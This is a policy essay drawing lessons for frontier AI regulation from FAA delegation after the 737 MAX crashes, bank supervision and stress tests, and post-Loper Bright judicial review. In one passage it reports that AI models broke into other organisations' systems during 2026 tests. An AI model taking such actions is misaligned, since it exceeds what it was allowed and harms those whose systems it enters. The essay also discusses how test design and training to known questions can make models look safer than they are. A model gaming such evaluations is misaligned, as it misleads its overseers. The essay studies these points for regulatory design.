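Democratic staff wrote the House report, which called the FAA's behaviour regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Two senior Republicans stressed that the FAA had followed its process, in a statement carried by AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*. The inspector general agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but still made 14 recommendations for changing it. The main facts about MCAS do not depend on which party is right about regulatory capture.

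### Tightening and handing back

The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded in the United States for 20 months. It set up an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to check Boeing's redesign of MCAS, and the team's work appears in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. But the Senate Commerce Committee's investigators found that Boeing had improperly influenced some of the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was recertifying the aircraft.

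Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual members of manufacturers' certification units, and manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also penalizes managers who interfere with unit members.

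These rules directly address what went wrong with MCAS, but they could not supply experienced engineers. Weeks after the law passed, the inspector general found that the FAA still had limited engineering resources and no thorough system for overseeing Boeing's unit, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the plug in the factory so that others could repair rivets, and someone had put it back without its four retaining bolts. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and the FAA's failure to make the company fix a known, recurring problem with its records of removed parts. The failure was in manufacturing, not design approval,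 but the FAA had again relied on a company's records without checking enough of the work behind them. The FAA's administrator told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off and too focused on paperwork audits.

The FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. In 2025 it renewed the company's delegated authority for three years, and from late September it again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. In October it raised the production cap to 42 a month. Alternating weeks is a sensible way to restore delegation, because the FAA can compare the faults its inspectors find with those Boeing's inspectors find.

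### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation point first to the safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the certification process with a major part in limiting fatal airliner crashes worldwide to an average of one per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. In August 2018 the FAA announced that the share of passengers killed in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years.

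Flying has been very safe under extensive delegation, but this does not show that delegation caused the improvement. Better engines, pilot training, weather forecasting and air traffic control also reduced accidents, and company-run units existed for only the last part of the period. American accident figures also exclude some failures of American certification, since both MAX crashes happened abroad.

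The second argument, that the government cannot staff every check, is stronger. Replacing Boeing's 1,500 unit members with FAA engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $300 million a year for one manufacturer. The government could afford that, but the new engineers would know less about Boeing's designs than the people they replaced, and most would probably come from Boeing.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review reasonably concluded that extensive delegation does not itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved and oversees it adequately. To catch the problem with MCAS, the FAA needed a few engineers who knew about the 2016 redesign, understood what it meant, and had the time and authority to question it, not 1,500 more engineers.

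### What aviation has that AI lacks

When a Boeing unit member approves a part, they check it against regulations that engineers have refined over decades, while an AI developer's safety tester usually has only the developer's own thresholds to apply. The unit member also has a legal duty to represent the FAA, which can withdraw the appointment but rarely does. Employees who test their company's AI model have no comparable duty to a government. The FAA can also refuse to let an aircraft fly, whereas the American and British testing bodies cannot block a model.

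AI also lacks the routine work that made delegation sensible in aviation. A regulator that followed the FAA's principle of delegating only what it understands well would delegate little of a frontier model's safety testing, because so much about each model is new. It could leave some tasks to the developer, such as rerunning an established test on a slightly changed model. Private auditors might do others, but the regulator would still need to understand any new capabilities.

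Experience accumulates much faster in aviation than in AI. American airlines make more than 10 million flights a year, and an aircraft type may stay in service for decades, so engineers can find a fault that appears once in a million flights and correct it in every aircraft of that type. AI models get far more use, but developers replace them within months, and a fix for one model may not work on the next.

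The most important difference may be independent accident investigation. The NTSB does not certify aircraft, so it has no earlier approval to defend, and Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s. It can only recommend changes, but its investigators have access to flight recorders, wreckage and maintenance records. It publishes their findings, so regulators, rival manufacturers and airlines can all learn from one company's accident. These findings are a large part of how the FAA's staff learn which tests and assumptions are unreliable.

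In its review of the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service, the FAA (2021) responded to the NTSB's safety recommendations, the international review, the final Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash and a Transportation Department panel. This process has a limit, because investigators learned about the MCAS flight-control software from a crash that killed 189 people, and the FAA did not act quickly enough to prevent another.

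AI has no equivalent independent investigator. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, the public learned about it from the companies. The EU AI Office has since demanded documents, but it also enforces the rules and may fine the companies it questions. An independent investigator would need a law requiring developers to preserve records of what the model did, the power to interview staff, and permission to publish. It would also need enough specialists to interpret the records, and would find them as hard to hire as regulators do.

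Aviation also collects lessons from mistakes that hurt nobody. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their errors confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. With a similar system, engineers at an AI developer could report a repeatedly failing safeguard without giving the regulator evidence for a fine. Such a system might have brought the Boeing engineers' questions about MCAS to people outside the company in 2016.

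## How do financial regulators examine firms that know more than they do?

A large bank knows far more about its own loans and trades than its supervisors do, much as Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did. Federal examiners have inspected American banks since the 1860s, and supervisors now have three main tools. They station examiners inside the largest banks, approve the models that banks use to measure their own risks, and run stress tests to see whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Stress tests have the best record, probably because supervisors design the test themselves and apply the same one to every bank.

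### Examiners inside the bank

Most American banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months. The largest also have resident examiners, who work in the bank's offices all year. The New York Times reported in 2012 that JPMorgan Chase had about 110 of them. Roughly 40 came from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, which supervises banks' parent companies. About 70 came from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises nationally chartered banks.

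Resident examiners can read board papers, loan files, internal audits and daily risk reports, and question anyone from a trader to the chief executive. The law lets them take testimony under oath. A bank cannot withhold information on grounds of commercial secrecy, and it can hand over legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against others. In return, examiners must keep what they learn confidential and can face prosecution if they leak it.

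An examiner who finds a problem can label it a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must fix, or a more urgent "matter requiring immediate attention". Supervisors also give each bank a confidential rating, and a poor rating can stop it from buying other banks. If the bank still doesn't act, supervisors can issue a binding order or fine it. AI developers have begun to compare the outside evaluators they let in to resident bank examiners, but no evaluator has powers like these.

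Examiners therefore have nearly all the access that AI testers lack. Their record shows how much can still go wrong.

### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim could interview anyone he liked, provided the results stayed secret. They became public when the commission investigating the crisis released them.

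Beim concluded that the biggest obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Supervisors had become too deferential to the banks and too averse to risk. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often pressed them to accept a consensus that weakened much of what they had found. Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who would speak up and encouraging them to do so.

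Two years later the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, clashed with colleagues who thought her conclusion went too far, and was fired after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The New York Fed denied firing her for her findings, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. One disputed firing is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern Beim had described from dozens of interviews.

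This kind of deference can develop even in an examiner who does not want a job at the bank, the motive at issue in studies of the revolving door. An examiner who sees the same managers every day needs their cooperation to do the work and depends on them to explain products that nobody else understands. Rotating examiners between banks reduces the problem, but the supervisor loses some knowledge of the bank with each rotation.

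### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled to more than $200 billion between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next morning.

The Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found that examiners had seen many of the bank's problems. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, while comparable banks had about 10. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* adds that examiners noted risks every year from 2020 to 2022 but issued no finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022. They planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk,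 but it failed first. Staff also spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement that the bank never received.

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure first on the bank's managers. It also concluded that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had done too little to make it fix the problems they found. Michael Barr, who led the review, added that looser rules for banks of this size and pressure from above for less assertive supervision had slowed examiners down. The Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%.

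Barr had run supervision since July 2022, so he was reviewing his own department and had an interest in blaming a policy his predecessor had set. But the Fed's independent inspector general reached a similar view. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach had not evolved with the bank's risks, and its first recommendation follows from that finding. For years, a team that handled regional banks had overseen a firm that was outgrowing that category.

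The number of open findings is a poor measure of how well supervisors understood the danger. The Federal Reserve's list includes defects in sanctions checks and in the oversight of outside suppliers, which had nothing to do with the run. Michelle Bowman, who replaced Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, told Congress that many past findings across the system concerned procedures or documents and had diverted examiners from serious financial risks (Bowman, 2026).

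Bowman's criticism is partly right about Silicon Valley Bank, since 31 findings of unequal importance made it harder to see which ones mattered. But some were important, including examiners' criticism in late 2021 of the bank's internal tests of whether it could meet large withdrawals. The examiners had the information they needed but no quick way to force a change at a bank that was still reporting good profits. An AI regulator could end up in the same position if its testers list dozens of weaknesses in a model and nobody has decided in advance which of them would stop a release.

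### When banks measure their own risk

Supervisors require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Rules agreed by an international committee of supervisors in Basel set the minimum at 8% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A loan with a risk weight of 50%, for example, counts for half its value.

The original rules fixed the weights. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so €100 million of such loans needed €8 million of capital. From 2007 European banks could instead estimate the chance that each borrower would default, once their supervisor had approved the model. A formula turned the estimate into a weight. For a typical company loan, on the formula's standard assumptions, a bank needs €9.2 million of capital per €100 million lent if the chance of default is 2%, and €7.4 million if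 it is 1%. A bank that reports 1% when the true figure is 2% therefore holds about a fifth less capital than it should.

Germany offered a way to test whether banks did this, because its banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, a bank could hold some loans under its own model and others under fixed weights. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used this staggered change and records of individual loans to compare lending under the two systems.

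Banks gave their supervisors estimates of default rates that were too low. An early version of *The limits of model-based regulation* puts the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so if a bank predicted that 1% of its borrowers would default, between 1.5% and 2% did. Loans made under the banks' own models had significantly lower risk weights than loans under fixed weights, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money.

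The period included the financial crisis, so even an honest model built on earlier, calmer years would have predicted too few defaults. But the crisis doesn't explain why banks understated risk most where they had the most capital to save, or why they charged higher interest on the loans made under their own models. The higher rates suggest that lending staff knew these borrowers were riskier than the estimates given to the supervisor indicated.

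Large banks, which could afford to build the models, gained at the expense of smaller ones. In a later survey of the research, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) report that banks had less room to exploit the models when their supervisors were more distant. This agrees with Beim's account of New York, where closeness to the banks had made supervisors deferential.

When Silicon Valley Bank's internal measures showed too much interest-rate risk, its managers changed the assumptions behind the measures and left most of the risk in place. At JPMorgan, a London trading unit was exceeding its risk limits in January 2012 when it adopted a new model that halved its reported risk. The unit lost about $6 billion that year.

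Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores risk. Banks can't easily manipulate such a rule, but it treats a government bond like a loan to a failing shop, which encourages them to choose risky assets. In 2017 the Basel committee agreed on a compromise that lets banks keep using their own models, but the resulting total of risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

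A frontier AI developer that designs its own tests has similar freedom. Its staff choose the tasks, the number of attempts and how hard to push the model. Each choice may be defensible, but together they can make the model look safer than it is. Approving the test plan in advance is weak protection, because German supervisors had approved the banks' models too. A regulator could copy the Basel compromise by running a small set of its own tests on every developer's models and investigating any company whose results look much better than the regulator's. It could also check whether the company acts as if it believes its own results, as German banks' interest rates showed whether they believed theirs. For example, a developer might report that a model gives hackers little help but forbid most of its own staff to use it.

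Thousands of loans default every year, so bank supervisors can eventually see whether a bank's credit risk model was wrong. An AI regulator would not want to wait for a biological attack to show that a developer had misjudged the risk. It could still record smaller predictions, such as how long a developer expected its safeguards to last, and compare them with how soon someone broke those safeguards.

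### The stress test of 2009

Early in 2009 investors did not know which American banks were solvent, so they distrusted all of them. In late February the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, began testing the 19 largest bank holding companies at once. Those companies held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, said in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) that more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists worked on the tests. That was about eight people for each company, and the tests took about ten weeks.

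The agencies first wrote two scenarios for the economy, one close to what forecasters expected and one considerably worse. Each company then estimated its losses and earnings through 2010 under both. Teams that each specialized in one kind of asset compared the 19 sets of estimates with one another and with the supervisors' own range of plausible loss rates, and changed the figures that looked too optimistic. An economist comparing 19 forecasts for the same recession can identify overly optimistic ones more easily than a resident examiner who sees only one bank's mortgage forecast.

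On 7 May the agencies published each company's results by name. In the worse scenario the 19 companies were projected to lose about $600 billion over two years, and ten of them had until November to raise a total of $74.6 billion in capital. *9 Of 10 Bank Holding Companies Make The Cut* (McIntyre, 2009) reported at the deadline that nine had succeeded. The companies had issued $39 billion of new shares, converted $23 billion of preferred shares into common ones and raised $9 billion by selling businesses and assets.

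Supervisors normally keep their judgements of individual banks secret, so publishing the test results was risky. Bad results could have started a run, and nobody would have believed results that looked too good. Investors could check the agencies' loss rates against their own, and more than half the companies failed, so the test was hard to dismiss as too lenient. The Federal Reserve (2009) concluded that the release had helped to restore public confidence, and GAO largely agreed when it reviewed the exercise the following year.

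Publishing the results worked partly because the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any company that could not raise it privately, which made a bad result much less frightening. Publication is less useful when the test is not demanding, as a European exercise in July 2010 showed. Only 7 of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and within months the Irish government needed an international rescue because of the country's banks.

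In 2009 the agencies relied on the companies' own estimates as a starting point. Over the next few years the Fed replaced those estimates with ones from its own models and began collecting detailed data on individual loans from the largest banks. Dodd-Frank, the 2010 law that reformed American financial regulation, made the stress test annual. Since 2020 each large bank's result has set part of its capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The Fed built its capacity in stages, starting with a few months of borrowed staff and a simple method, then adding data and models once the test had proved useful. An AI testing body could follow that order, but the Fed already had the power to make banks show it their records when it began.

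### Opening the test and cutting the staff

The 2026 stress test modeled unemployment of 10%, a 30% fall in house prices and a 58% fall in the stock market. All 32 banks passed (ABC News, *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks*, 2026). They would have lost $708 billion on loans, and their combined capital ratio would have fallen from 12.8% to 11.2%, still far above the 4.5% minimum. The same afternoon, JPMorgan announced a larger dividend and plans to buy back $50 billion of its shares.

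The decline in capital was the smallest since the 2020 reform, but it had no effect on requirements. The Fed had voted in February to leave the banks' buffers unchanged while it reconsidered the test, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). Barr, still a Fed governor, dissented and wrote in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) that the buffers should reflect each bank's current risks. Because banks did unusually well in the 2026 test, the freeze may have left some with higher requirements than the new results would have produced.

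The reconsideration began when banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, complaining that its secret stress test models led to volatile and sometimes unjustified capital requirements (Hintze, 2026). The Fed had announced changes that same month, citing shifts in administrative law. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on them, and on 30 September 2026 its board adopted the final rules by six votes to one. The Fed will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on any major change to its models, and it will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

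From 2028, a bank's capital buffer will reflect the average of its results from two years of stress tests. If its capital falls by 3 percentage points in one year's test and by 5 in the next, the buffer will reflect a fall of 4 points. This gives banks more time to adjust, and the Fed expects year-to-year swings in requirements to shrink by about half. But a bank that suddenly takes on more risk will need only half the extra capital in the first year.

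Supporters of publishing the models argue that outsiders will find mistakes in them and that a bank should be able to see how the Fed arrived at a requirement that may cost it billions. Barr, the only governor to vote against the final rules, argued a year earlier in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that banks would game a published model and that the stress test would offer "illusory comfort". A bank that knows the formula can buy the assets whose losses the formula underestimates. Seeking comments also slows updates to the models. Bao Yilong (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, quotes a harsher critic, the former Fed official Christopher Appel, who would stop using the test to set capital requirements but keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

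An AI regulator would also have to decide how much to disclose about its tests. The 2009 test shows the value of publishing results, while Barr objects to publishing the exact test in advance. His concern applies to AI too, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them safely even if the model was no safer otherwise. A regulator could publish its method and results but keep the questions secret until it retired them.

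The Fed has also been cutting its supervisory staff. Bowman told employees in October 2025 that the supervision division in Washington would shrink from about 500 people to 350 by the end of 2026, according to Banking Dive. Most examiners work for the 12 regional Reserve Banks, so the cut falls mainly on the people who write policy and compare banks with one another. Barr objected in a speech that the Fed had needed nearly a decade to build this capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025).

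A further reorganisation followed in October 2026. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Fed will divide supervision into five regions, each with a single leader, and raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Bowman argues that inflation and economic growth push small, safe banks into rules meant for giants. That is a fair complaint about thresholds that Congress or the Fed fixed years ago. But the Fed blamed lighter standards for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size in its review of that bank, and it won't be clear whether the smaller staff can spot the next such case until rates rise or markets fall again.

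Bowman also wants to replace subjective judgements of a bank's management with measurable factors in the rating system. Examiners could defend such ratings more easily. Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses were measurable, but an earlier warning sign, its managers' habit of changing inconvenient assumptions, was not.

### Who pays the supervisors

Financial regulators can afford specialists partly because the industry pays for them. The OCC charges each national bank a fee twice a year, based mainly on its size, and spends more than $1 billion a year without an appropriation from Congress. The FDIC gets its money from the premiums banks pay for deposit insurance. The Fed covers its costs mainly with interest on the bonds it owns, and since Dodd-Frank it has also charged the largest banks for their supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority raises a budget of more than £700 million almost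 entirely from the firms it regulates. The European Central Bank also charges the banks it supervises.

These bodies also set their own salaries. A 1989 law freed the American bank regulators from the General Schedule and required them to keep their pay comparable so that they would not poach each other's staff. Their senior specialists can earn well above the General Schedule's maximum. Employees of the Reserve Banks and the Financial Conduct Authority aren't civil servants.

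The money has not solved every staffing problem. Bank examiners leave sooner than they used to, and the Fed's supervision staff shrank before Silicon Valley Bank failed, though not for lack of funds. Still, the arrangement spares supervisors the yearly uncertainty about funding that has troubled CAISI, whose appropriation is about a hundredth of the OCC's budget.

A levy has an obvious danger, which is that the supervisor loses income when a firm leaves. Before 2008, American firms could leave.

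### Choosing a supervisor

An American bank's supervisor depends on its charter, the licence under which it operates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank with a national charter answered to the OCC, and a state-chartered bank answered to its state and to either the Fed or the FDIC. A savings bank could answer to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which relied on fees from the firms it supervised. A bank that disliked its supervisor could apply for a different charter.

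Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007. Washington Mutual, another large lender, was already under the OTS and paid between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue. OTS examiners repeatedly criticised Washington Mutual's lending, but the agency took no serious action until 2008, the year the lender became the largest bank failure in American history. The OTS also oversaw AIG, an insurer, because AIG owned a small savings bank. AIG's London unit had sold enormous amounts of insurance against losses on mortgage securities, a business that few OTS staff understood.

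Lenient supervision does not fully explain these failures, since Citigroup, which the OCC and the Fed supervised, also needed rescuing. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) provides better evidence that supervisors differ in strictness. It studies state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule, so both see the same banks in similar condition. Federal examiners downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state examiners did.

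Investment banks had even more freedom. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme to supervise the largest ones as whole groups, and five joined, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The firms needed a group-wide supervisor to satisfy European rules, and the programme let them use their own models to calculate their capital. By late September 2008 Lehman had collapsed, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to rescue takeovers, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had put themselves under the Fed. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that month and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". Firms could leave the programme at any time, as AI developers can withdraw from their agreements with CAISI and UK AISI.

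Dodd-Frank abolished the OTS and moved most of its work to the OCC. Banks can still change charters, but one under a serious enforcement order generally can't switch until its old and new supervisors agree on a plan to deal with the problem.

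## How do US courts now review technical rules, and what does that mean for AI?

The Federal Reserve cited shifts in administrative law when it decided to change its stress tests, although no judge had ruled against it. An AI regulator would also work under the threat of lawsuits. A developer that lost months of sales because of a test result could sue the agency, and the judge would probably know less about AI than either side.

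Since 2024, US courts have decided for themselves what a statute means, but they still give agencies considerable room on facts and policy. A regulator's technical staff therefore matter as much as ever in disputes over facts and policy, but much less in disputes over what a statute means.

### Chevron's two steps

For forty years, courts also gave agencies some latitude in interpreting the law. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), an environmental group challenged a rule under the Clean Air Act, which required a permit for building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could install a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the factory. The Supreme Court upheld the rule and set out a method for reviewing any agency's interpretation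 of a law it administers.

At the first step, the judge used the ordinary tools of legal interpretation to decide whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the agency's opinion didn't matter. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge, at the second step, accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judge preferred another.

Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin point out in *After Chevron* that this method, known as Chevron deference, changed the result only when a judge disagreed with an agency's reading of a law but found it reasonable. Lower courts still relied on it constantly. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, counts more than 18,000 citations of the Chevron decision, or about 450 a year. The Supreme Court last deferred to an agency on this basis in 2016.

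### What Loper Bright changed and what it kept

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a suit by fishing companies over a rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their boats. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies act and requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of a statute. Under *Chevron*, they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but that reading now loses if the judge thinks another is better.

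An agency can still try to persuade the judge, who is free to reject its reading of a statute. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), that reading carries more weight if the agency considered the matter thoroughly, reasoned well and has been consistent over time. The majority in *Loper Bright* (2024) added that an agency's view may be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

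Congress can also openly give an agency discretion. For example, a nuclear safety law requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that term by regulation. Congress can instead tell an agency to fill in the details of a law, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides the limits of the agency's discretion and checks that it reasoned properly, but leaves the choice within those limits to the agency.

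Judges must still respect an agency's findings of fact and choices of policy, because the 1946 Act itself requires it. Earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron also stand. The Supreme Court hasn't finished working out how far its rejection of deference goes. In October 2026, during a case about whether trial judges must defer to the commission that writes sentencing guidelines, Justice Gorsuch worried that the ruling could blow a "pretty big hole" in it, according to Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?*

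### Who should answer a technical question?

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress doesn't hand power to an agency every time it writes an unclear sentence, because many ambiguities are accidental. He argued that judges are trained to interpret legal text and had handled technical statutes before 1984. He added that they can draw on briefs from parties and outsiders who know the subject well.

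Justice Kagan replied in dissent that some questions remain open after a judge has used every legal tool. For example, the FDA regulates proteins as biological products, so someone has to decide when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein. Another agency protects "distinct" populations of endangered animals, which may mean deciding how much two groups of squirrels must differ. Answering such questions well takes scientific knowledge, experience of running the program or a choice between competing goals, and Kagan thought Congress would want the agency to answer them.

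Kagan had used AI as an example when the Court heard the case, saying Congress knows judges are "not competent with respect to deciding all the questions about AI" that will arise, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Conservative Justices Appear Willing in Oral Argument to Undo or Narrow Chevron* (2024). She also said Congress can barely see a week ahead in this field, let alone a decade, according to Roll Call.

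Frontier AI exposes a weakness in both arguments. Roberts relies on well-informed parties, but the developer is the best-informed party in a dispute over an unreleased model. Unless the agency has tested the model itself, the judge will hear only the developer's expert account and objections to it. Kagan relies on agencies that have experts. She wrote that the FDA probably has scores of scientists who can discuss a protein, but CAISI has only a small staff.

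The majority also complained that Chevron let agencies reverse their readings of a law as often as they liked, which left the public unable to plan. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) examined two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had upheld under Chevron, and found that agencies seldom reversed those readings. The finding weakens this complaint but does not affect the majority's main argument, which is about the wording of the 1946 Act.

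### How agencies have fared since 2024

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) studied 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling. It counted a decision as a win for the agency whenever the judge agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the rule later failed for another reason.

| How the judge settled the question | Cases | Agency wins |
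|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under Chevron had settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The judge chose the best reading of an unclear term | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

An earlier study by the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found that agencies won 77% of the cases in which courts applied Chevron and 56% of those in which they applied Skidmore. Agencies now do about as well as they used to under Skidmore, but the Skidmore factors don't seem to help them much. Judges considered the factors in 15 of the 49 cases in which they chose the best reading, and agencies won eight of those 15.

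With 91 cases, chance alone could move the overall figure by about ten points in either direction, and the figures for the smaller groups are less certain still. Persuading a judge that a statute gives an agency discretion also may not raise the agency's chances to 89%, because judges may be more likely to find discretion, rather than call the statute clear, when they already favour the agency or its rule.

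Goodwin and Holm, with Arvind Salem, examine this possibility in *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* (2026), a paper from the Center for Progressive Reform, which generally favours regulation. Using 83 of the same cases, they suggest that judges tend to rule in line with their own policy preferences, but they acknowledge that the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

Supporters of the ruling read the same figures differently. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats agencies' falling success in court as the purpose of the decision, since judges are again saying what the law is. In the foundation's *Center for Progressive Reform Once Again Distorts Loper Bright and Judicial Review* (2026), Ryan Mulvey, one of the lawyers who represented the fishing companies, denies that the data show a large shift towards judicial activism. The foundation and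 the Center for Progressive Reform have both campaigned on the issue for years, and the numbers are too small to settle this disagreement.

Other evidence suggests that the end of Chevron deference has had a modest effect. A Justice Department lawyer said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). *How Courts Reviewed FDA Action Before Chevron* (Orr, Trinh and Yin 2026) found that the FDA won as often before the 1984 Chevron decision as after it, although judges came to rely on Chevron to explain those rulings. An agency with the FDA's reputation may not need a doctrine of deference, but a new AI agency would start without that reputation.

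Win rates also leave out rules that agencies never write, including useful ones they abandon because their lawyers worry about losing in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) expected some agencies to respond to the ruling by avoiding expansive readings of their statutes.

### Large powers, weak reasons, fines and late lawsuits

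Several other doctrines could do as much damage to an AI rule as *Loper Bright*. One is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine and held that the EPA could not use a general phrase in the Clean Air Act to push power companies from coal towards cleaner sources. A year later the Court used the same reasoning to stop the government from cancelling about $430 billion of student debt.

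The justices disagree about how much courts should rely on the major questions doctrine. In February 2026 the Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. A rule that let an agency keep frontier models off the market would probably raise a major question, but a rule that made AI developers report their test results probably would not.

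Even an agency with clear authority has to give good reasons, because a judge can strike down a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), officials had dropped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the officials because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court suspended an air pollution plan that the EPA had designed for 23 states. Separate lawsuits had taken about half of those states out of the plan, and the EPA had not properly explained whether its calculations still held for the rest.

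Ohio v. EPA was a five-to-four decision, and the dissenters thought hardly anyone had raised the objection when the EPA invited comments. An AI agency therefore needs people who can find the serious objections among many comments and answer them. If a proposed testing rule drew 200 separate technical objections, and an engineer needed two days to check and answer each, the replies would take 400 working days, or nearly two years of one person's time.

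Judges can be deferential when the agency has done this work. In 1983 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A 2025 case is closer to frontier AI. The FDA had refused to let companies sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids because the companies lacked strong evidence that the products helped smokers quit. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the companies' complaint that the agency had never told them clearly what evidence it wanted and had then changed its mind. An AI regulator could rely on this ruling if it had to judge models before anyone had agreed on a standard test.

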